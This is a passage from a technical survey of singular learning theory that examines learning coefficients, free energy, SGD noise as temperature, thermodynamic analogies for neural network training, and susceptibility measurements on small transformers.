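Both interventions moved the outcome in the intended direction. Adding almost-nested sequences raised the estimated λ of nesting networks and hardly changed that of counting networks, as planned. Adding sequences with almost equal counts lowered the estimate for all the networks, and most for the nesting networks. This shifted the difference in λ the right way, but not for the reason Wang and Murfet had intended.

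Changing the data and observing the result gives stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not show that λ is what matters. The almost-nested sequences fail only because they end with two extra closing parentheses, so they directly reward careful counting. Someone who knew nothing about learning coefficients might have predicted the same effect.

The original data also produced a mixture of the two rules. If we read the mean accuracy as the share of networks that check nesting, the odds are about 2 to 1, or a free energy difference of 0.8 nats. With 10,000 training examples, these odds require the two learning coefficients to be within 0.09 of each other, unless the constants happen to cancel a larger difference. A simpler explanation is that each training run settles on one rule early, so the runs do not sample the whole posterior.

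### Is a degenerate solution simple?

A small λ need not mean a short description. In the normal-mean model, λ is ½ whether the true mean is 0 or 0.73158, although the second number takes longer to write down. The term λ log n is the code length needed to state the parameters to the precision the data require, not the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

Lakkapragada mentions a case where degeneracy and simplicity seem to diverge. On a sine-wave regression problem, a wide network that memorized the data had a lower estimated λ than a linear model built from sine waves. But the two models have different architectures, and the simplicity argument compares solutions within one network. In September 2026, Levine posed the question for a single network as an open problem. The network adds numbers modulo an odd p, and some of its exact solutions use waves of a single frequency,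 readable from the weights. The problem is to prove or refute that every exact solution with the smallest local learning coefficient has this single-frequency form. The smallest interesting case has p = 5 and nine hidden units.

### Terms that do not grow with n

The constants c_k are often large enough to matter. In the polygon network, leaving them out moves the predicted crossing from 601 to about 445. Chen and colleagues included only the prior density at each solution, and the remaining constants are harder to calculate. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet says that theory alone could not establish that these transitions occur, even in small networks, because the lower-order terms are unknown.

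The problem could be much worse in large networks. Suppose two solutions each have a million curved directions, and the curvatures of one are on average 1 percent higher. Their free energies then differ by ½ × 1,000,000 × 0.01, or about 5,000 nats. At n = 1,000,000, λ would have to differ by about 360 to outweigh this. Because λ log n grows with n and the constants do not, the constants eventually become negligible, but in this example that may take far more data than any dataset contains.

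Measured values of λ can absorb some of these constants. Lakkapragada estimated λ for polynomials of degree up to 1,000 and obtained less than half the degree, although the model is regular. The tether in the estimator, which hides directions of low curvature, is a more likely cause than Lakkapragada's explanation that different polynomials coincide when the inputs come from a short interval, because two polynomials that agree on an interval agree everywhere. If the tether is the cause, the estimate describes the loss at a finite resolution. This may be more relevant to a real network than the exact λ, but the theorem does not cover it.

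### Coordinates and priors

The entropy that Zhang and colleagues define depends on how one parameterizes the model, although they state that it does not because it uses the determinant of the Hessian. Doubling the scale of a parameter divides the corresponding curvature by four, which changes the determinant. In their linear network, curvature also differs between weights that compute the same function. If the output is w₁w₂x and the best product is 1, the curvature is 2 at the weights (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

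Smith and Le point out that the evidence has no such ambiguity, as long as the prior changes along with the coordinates. Smooth changes of coordinates and ordinary changes of prior also leave the learning coefficient λ unchanged. But simplicity is still not a property of the function alone, because the architecture and prior determine how much volume a function has. In the two-input unit, fixing the bias at zero reduces the share of "always yes" from 10.8 percent to zero.

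### Does training follow the posterior?

The argument so far concerns the posterior, but most networks learn by gradient descent. Murfet says in the interview that the step from sample size to training time has no rigorous justification. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimizes its own free energy, with a temperature that rises with the learning rate. Whether training reaches the equilibrium that minimizes this free energy is a separate question.

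Vaintrob's post describes a case where Bayesian learning and gradient descent must differ. In the parity problem, the correct answer depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. A short program solves the problem, so with enough data that program has a low free energy and the tradeoff between accuracy and complexity favors it. But learning methods like SGD cannot find it in a reasonable time.

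The free energy has nevertheless helped predict what networks do in experiments such as the bracket one. In the interview, Murfet also reports four or five distinct stages in the training of a three-million-parameter language model, most of them hard to see in the loss curve, but adds that nobody knows whether the same account applies to very large models.

### Opposing staircases

In the polygon network, each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated λ. Chen and colleagues called this pattern "opposing staircases", and Levine turned it into an open mathematical problem. The problem concerns deep linear networks, whose training one can solve exactly. Starting from small weights, such a network learns the main patterns in the data one at a time, usually the strongest first. In a network with two layers, the strength a of a pattern grows according to

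τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where s is its final strength and τ sets the time scale. It stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to s. The loss therefore forms a staircase, with a plateau whenever the network has learned exactly k patterns.

Each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The local learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum, so the first task is to find a replacement. Levine suggests one candidate, the exponent that describes how the volume of parameters with loss within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below, shrinks as ε approaches zero. The second task is to prove or refute that the replacement increases as the loss decreases.

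Even the smallest example, a network with two weights and loss ½(s − ab)², counts against this candidate. The saddle is at a = b = 0. Nearby, the loss differs from its value at the saddle by about −sab, so it stays within ε of that value when |ab| is at most about ε/s. The volume of that region shrinks as ε log(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1. At the minimum, where ab = s, the exponent is ½. Both the loss and the exponent are therefore lower at the minimum than at the saddle, so there is no tradeoff between them.

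More patterns do not fix this. Near any saddle, a surface where the loss equals the saddle's value separates points with higher loss from points with lower loss. Points within a distance proportional to ε of this surface always satisfy the condition, so the exponent cannot exceed 1. In a two-layer linear network, the exponent is exactly 1 at every saddle.

A quantity that does climb is the ordinary learning coefficient of a narrower network with only k hidden units, for which the kth saddle is the best solution. With four inputs, four outputs and patterns of strength 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the strengths in Levine's illustration, the values are:

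| Patterns learned | Loss | Candidate exponent | λ with k hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.72 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Loss falls and λ rises with each pattern learned, but a Bayesian choosing among these five networks would not add the patterns one at a time as n grows. On a plot of loss against λ, the three middle rows lie above the straight line from the first row to the last. With equal constants, none of these three has the lowest free energy at any n, so the choice jumps from no patterns directly to all four. If each pattern were half as strong as the one before, each of the five networks would in turn have the lowest free energy as n grew. Gradient descent can learn the patterns one by one in both cases, with delays that also depend on the initial weights.

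## Temperature and equilibrium in networks trained by gradient descent, up to 2026

In the correspondence, free energy, average energy and heat capacity are properties of the posterior. Gradient descent produces a single set of weights and does not sample the posterior. Some researchers therefore treat the randomness of training as thermal noise, with the learning rate as the temperature. Others sample a Boltzmann distribution around the final weights once training is over.

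### Langevin dynamics

A particle in a warm liquid drifts toward lower energy while molecules knock it about at random. Langevin dynamics describes this motion:

dw = −∇E(w) dt + √(2T) dW

Here ∇E is the gradient of the energy, and dW stands for random kicks, equally strong in every direction. Suppose many such particles have density p(w). The drift produces a flow −p∇E, and the kicks spread particles out of crowded regions, which adds a flow −T∇p. If p is proportional to exp(−E/T), then ∇p = −p∇E/T and the two flows cancel at every point. The Boltzmann distribution is therefore stationary, meaning that once the particles reach it, their density stops changing.

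With E = βnL_n − log φ and T = 1, this distribution is the tempered posterior. A computer must take finite steps, which widens the distribution slightly. For K = w², Cai calculates an average energy of 1/(2(1 − s)), where s is the step size times nβ. At s = 0.05 this is 0.526 instead of 0.5.

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) analyzes Langevin training because its stationary distribution is known. The paper notes that Langevin training differs from ordinary training in that it runs in continuous time and adds uniform noise to the exact gradient, while the noise in SGD comes from the data.

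### The noise in stochastic gradient descent

SGD moves the weights by the learning rate η times a gradient estimated from a batch of B examples. The error of this estimate has covariance C(w)/B, where C(w) is the covariance of single-example gradients. If C(w) were c times the identity matrix at every w, SGD with small steps would have a stationary distribution proportional to exp(−L_n/T), with T = ηc/(2B).

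Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, asked how closely SGD can match a posterior if one tunes the learning rate. They assumed normally distributed noise, a constant C near the minimum, small steps and a quadratic loss with a positive definite Hessian H. The last assumption excludes singular minima. Under these conditions, the stationary distribution is normal with a covariance Σ that satisfies

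ΣH + HΣ = (η/B) C

In the normal-mean model with a flat prior, n = 100, B = 10 and a sample variance of 1, their best learning rate is 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.01, equal to the posterior variance.

With more parameters, a single learning rate is usually not enough. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, C is close to H for large n, and the equation gives a variance of η/(2B) in every direction, whatever the curvature. The posterior variance in a direction of curvature h is 1/(nh). For two directions with curvatures 1 and 100, the best learning rate gives:

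| Curvature | n × posterior variance | n × SGD variance | Posterior energy | SGD energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Both distributions have a total energy of 1, which is d/2, so a measurement of average energy would agree with equipartition even though 99 percent of the energy is in one direction. Mandt and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, multiplying the gradient by a suitable multiple of C⁻¹ recovers the exact posterior, but this is impractical for a large network.

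### When training ends at a single point

In the two-weight model, with observations of mean ab, the noise also depends on position. Suppose the sample mean is 0, and let g be ab minus the mean of the current batch. SGD subtracts ηbg from a and ηag from b, so each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²g². With η = 0.1, B = 10 and a sample variance of 1, this difference halves about every 700 steps. The loss keeps ab close to 0, so both weights shrink toward the origin. There the gradient is zero for every batch, so the noise disappears too.

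SGD therefore ends at a single point, whereas each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.57 under the posterior at n = 100 with standard normal priors. The origin is the most degenerate point of this loss, but SGD goes there because of how its noise varies, not because of the prior mass nearby.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports related behavior in larger networks. With noiseless training labels, the strength of the leading pattern ended at a single value. With noisy labels, it had roughly a Boltzmann distribution after a finite time, although the paper suggests that this distribution may also eventually shrink to a point.

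### Steady states with circulation

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured the gradient noise of three image-classification networks. Only 0.3 to 2 percent of the eigenvalues of the noise's covariance matrix C were appreciably nonzero. The eigenvalues hardly changed during training, so they treated the noise as strongly directional but nearly constant. However, the noisy directions could still rotate while the eigenvalues stayed constant.

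If the stationary density of SGD is written as exp(−Φ/T), training lowers the average of Φ minus T times the entropy. Any density minimizes an expression of this form if Φ is defined from its own logarithm, so the more informative result is that Φ equals the training loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Otherwise the most probable weights need not be at a minimum of the loss.

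The rest of the gradient can push the weights around in loops. Chaudhari and Soatto derive closed loops by assuming that this remaining force neither spreads nor concentrates probability. In a small network that they trained for 100,000 epochs, the weights showed slow periodic components and long-lasting correlations. But directional noise does not always cause loops. For a quadratic loss with constant noise, loops occur only if the noise and the curvature have different axes. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100, the axes coincide, so there are no loops, but the distribution is still not the posterior.

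A review by Huang and Deng (2026), *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, treats such non-equilibrium steady states as a better description of SGD than thermal equilibrium. It also describes an unresolved dispute about occasional very large gradient errors. Some researchers model them as a process with sudden long jumps, while others attribute them to noise that varies with position or, in language models, to uneven word frequencies.

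Position-dependent noise also changes how quickly training escapes from a minimum. With squared error, the noise grows with the loss L. If the temperature is kL for some constant k, the usual ratio of barrier height to temperature becomes the integral of dL/(kL), which is (1/k) times the logarithm of the loss at the top of the barrier divided by the loss at the minimum. The escape time then grows as a power of that loss ratio. Huang and Deng report a similar derivation by Mori and colleagues, which replaces the exponential Arrhenius law with a power law. The power law is another reason to doubt the Arrhenius comparison that Lakkapragada used for grokking.

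Training may also stop long before it reaches any stationary distribution. In a direction of curvature h, the influence of SGD's starting point takes about 1/(ηh) steps to fade, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, a run of 10,000 steps is too short for directions with curvature below about 0.001. These nearly flat directions are the ones that can make λ smaller than d/2.

### Competing temperatures

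At least four quantities now go by the name of temperature:

| Temperature | Distribution | How to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/β | Tempered posterior for a fixed dataset | Raise the exponent |
| 1/n | Ordinary posterior, compared across sample sizes | Collect more data |
| 1/(nβ) | Samples drawn around a trained network | Change the sampler's setting |
| ηc/(2B) | SGD, if its noise were uniform | Lower the learning rate or enlarge the batch |

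One can convert between the training temperature and the Bayesian temperature only in simple cases. In the normal-mean model with learning rate η = 0.1 and batch size B = 10, the training temperature is 0.005, which corresponds to nβ = 200, so β = 2 when n = 100 and β = 0.02 when n = 10,000. Collecting more data lowers the Bayesian temperature 1/n but leaves the training temperature unchanged. If every batch contains the whole dataset, the training temperature is zero even when the posterior is wide.

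Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, which raises the training temperature for a given learning rate. If 90 percent carries over, the temperature is ten times as high as it would be without momentum.

### Neural thermodynamic laws

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, start from a loss shaped like a river valley:

L(x, y) = c(y) + ½ a(y) x²

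The weights fluctuate quickly across the valley (x) and move slowly along the river (y). If the gradient noise has the same variance σ² everywhere, x has variance ησ²/(2a) for small steps. The average loss from these fluctuations is ησ²/4, which does not depend on the steepness a. This is equipartition at temperature ησ²/2, but it requires equal noise in every direction. If the noise variance were proportional to a, as in the regular models above, steeper directions would have more energy.

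Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, to test the prediction that loss rises linearly with the learning rate. They trained it for 10,000 steps and varied the final learning rate, η. At all but the smallest rates, the validation loss was close to 3.145 + 110η. From the slope, which they call a heat capacity, they inferred about 5 million steep directions, or 4 percent of the parameters. At very low final rates the loss rose again, because the rate had fallen too quickly for the fluctuations to settle.

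That heat capacity measures how the loss responds to the learning rate, whereas the heat capacity in the dictionary is a posterior variance. The count of 5 million is not an estimate of 2λ either. Its derivation assumes equal noise in all steep directions and uses a simplified version of the training algorithm.

Their entropic force has a closer Bayesian counterpart. Fluctuations across the valley push the weights toward places where it is wider. On average, the weights move along the river as if the loss were

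c(y) + (ησ²/4) log a(y)

With a locally flat prior, integrating x out of the posterior, taking the negative logarithm and dividing by n gives c(y) + (1/(2n)) log a(y), plus a constant. The two expressions agree if 1/n is replaced by ησ²/2, the temperature of the training noise. In this toy valley, the entropic force therefore corresponds to the Occam factor at that temperature.

They looked for the entropic force in GPT-2 by comparing runs that used learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 before reaching the same final rate. Without the force, the loss should depend mainly on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The three loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against this sum, so any force was small in the early part of training, which was all they had the resources to study. The slight differences between the curves suggested a valley that narrows downstream, in which case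 the force would slow progress.

### An entropic force without random noise

*Neural Thermodynamics*, by Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), uses "entropic force" for an effect of taking finite steps. A gradient step moves the weights by −η∇L. Following the gradient continuously for the same time moves them by −η∇L + ½η²H∇L, to second order, because the gradient changes along the way. The two agree if the continuous path instead follows the gradient of

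L + (η/4)|∇L|²

since the gradient of |∇L|²/4 is ½H∇L. With batches, the added term becomes η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient.

Ziyin and colleagues call this term an effective entropy. It does not count states, and part of it remains even when training is deterministic because every batch contains all the data. It has a plus sign, so training reduces it, whereas a physical system at fixed temperature lowers its free energy by increasing its entropy.

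In a network of rectified linear units, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves the output, and therefore the loss, unchanged, but it changes the added term. Without weight decay, that term is lowest when the average squared gradients of the layers are equal. In the two-weight model this condition is a² = b², which agrees with the exact shrinkage of a² − b² found above. The balance also appeared in a small network trained on handwritten digits. In an image classifier, the gradients grew after the first cut in the learning rate, as expected if the penalty on them had weakened.

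They call the balance an equipartition theorem, but it equalizes squared gradients between layers instead of assigning each quadratic direction an average energy of half the temperature. It also differs from the posterior, where a typical sample in the two-weight model lies on one arm of the cross, with one weight much larger than the other.

The laws in both papers concern training. Changing the learning rate or the batch size changes all of these forces without changing the model's evidence.

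### Entropy production and function space

In *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I*, Okanohara (2026) follows the distribution of weights over many possible training runs. He defines "entropy production" as the squared speed at which probability moves through weight space, averaged over the runs and added up over time. If every run has to move its weights a distance of 2, the total entropy production over a training time τ is at least 4/τ, so the minimum is higher for faster training. For Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature, the total equals the drop in free energy, which is the average loss minus temperature times entropy.

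Okanohara distinguishes this cost from heat, and distinguishes the distribution of runs from Bayesian belief. The cost also depends on the parameters' scale. Expressing the weights in units half as large quadruples the cost but does not change the evidence if the prior is rescaled to match, so a low cost does not imply a good model.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, describe the functions a network computes instead of its weights. One matrix, M, gives the speed at which training corrects errors in each direction of function space. A second matrix gives the entropic cost of each direction, that is, how quickly the number of weight settings falls as the function changes that way. Their fluctuation free energy is

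(σ²/2) log det(M⁻¹ + cost matrix)

where σ² is the strength of the noise. Suppose that the speeds are 1 and 10 and the costs are 0.1 and 1. Pairing the high speed with the low cost gives a determinant of 0.4, while the opposite pairing gives 1.21. The free energy therefore favors fast learning in directions that many weight settings can produce. For networks of rectified linear units, they argue that these are the smooth directions.

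The formula resembles an Occam factor, but the paper derives its weighting from the training dynamics "in place of a Bayesian posterior". The preference disappears without noise. The derivation also assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions of function space, which is not true of ordinary batch noise.

### Sampling around a trained network

The local methods described earlier do not require knowing how trained weights are distributed. They sample a local posterior around the trained weights w\*, with the Gaussian tether of strength γ as the prior. The researcher adds the Langevin noise deliberately, but minibatch gradients and finite steps still introduce errors. Mandt and colleagues show that near a quadratic minimum these errors make the sampled distribution too wide, and that the excess width vanishes only as the step size goes to zero.

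Besides the mean-energy estimate of λ, such samples can measure how the local posterior would respond to different data. If a fraction h of a new kind of data enters the training distribution, the loss changes by hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The Boltzmann weight gains a factor exp(−nβhΔL). For small h, the average of any quantity A therefore changes at the rate −nβ Cov(A, ΔL). Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

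χ = −Cov(A, ΔL)

Physicists call this linear response. With the same kind of formula, they use a magnet's fluctuations when there is no field to predict how it reacts to a weak field. In the normal-mean model with a flat prior and the population loss, mixing in a fraction h of data with mean 1 moves the posterior mean by h. The formula correctly gives χ = 1/(nβ), the variance of w.

Baker and colleagues applied this in April 2025 to a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. For each head, A was the change in loss when only that head's weights varied. They measured each head's susceptibility to thousands of individual tokens in context, then looked for the main patterns in the resulting table.

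The strongest pattern accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. It was common to all the heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 percent, but it had one sign on the five heads of the induction circuit and the opposite sign on the rest. This circuit continues repeated text. If "Art" followed "Prior" earlier, the circuit predicts "Art" when "Prior" appears again. Earlier experiments that switched off heads had already identified the circuit, so finding it again was a successful check of the method. The result held in four separately trained networks. Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality the main limitation.

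Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, described in the previous section, used such responses to design training data. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, November 2026) tested another prediction by retraining. A transformer with 15 million parameters learned from grids of varying density to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. Susceptibilities for the sites that must be occupied to complete a path were larger at low density, which suggested that sparse grids teach the rule better. Networks retrained on mostly sparse grids did learn more quickly to produce connected paths.

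In a second network, which simulated colliding grains, a susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions. This match in timing is weaker evidence than the retraining experiment, which tested a consequence and confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size.

### Cai's variance probe

Imai's variance estimator needs no reference loss. In a large network, however, one usually measures the loss on a batch, and the measured value varies even when the weights do not. If σ² is the variance of one batch measurement and each recorded loss averages N of them, the estimator becomes

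(nβ)² × [variance of the true loss + σ²/N]

The factor (nβ)² magnifies small errors. In Cai's test with K = w², nβ was 10,000, σ was 0.002 and N was 64. The noise term was therefore 6.25, and the raw estimate averaged 6.83 even though λ is 0.5.

Cai's correction evaluates the loss on several fresh batches at the same weights. These losses differ only because the batches do, so their spread gives an estimate of σ²/N to subtract. The corrected estimate was 0.58, compared with 0.55 expected for that step size. The correction removes noise from the loss measurements but not errors in how the sampler moves.

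For the five digit-recognition networks described earlier, Cai obtained:

| Epoch | Raw variance estimate | Corrected estimate | Share due to batch noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
| 40 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
| 100 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the raw estimate fell while the corrected one rose, so the noise had hidden a change of direction.

The late rise in the variance probe reflects a real change in how the loss varied near the weights, but slope may account for much of it, so the rise does not establish that λ increased. On a linear loss with slope g, the probe gives (nβ)²|g|²/γ, and the mean-energy estimate gives the same number with a negative sign. With nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and |g| = 0.01, the probe gives 1, although there is no minimum and no learning coefficient to estimate. The size of the late rise also varied greatly with the width of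 the tether, and Cai reports that removing the linear part of the loss variation eliminated the rise.

A local measurement describes the loss surface near w\* at the scale set by nβ and γ. The same sampler would also give an energy, a variance and a set of susceptibilities around weights written by hand. Even a sampler that reaches equilibrium around w\* therefore gives no evidence that training was in equilibrium when it reached w\*. Testing for equilibrium in training would require many independent runs, to see whether they reach each solution as often as the posterior predicts and whether those frequencies stay the same when training continues.
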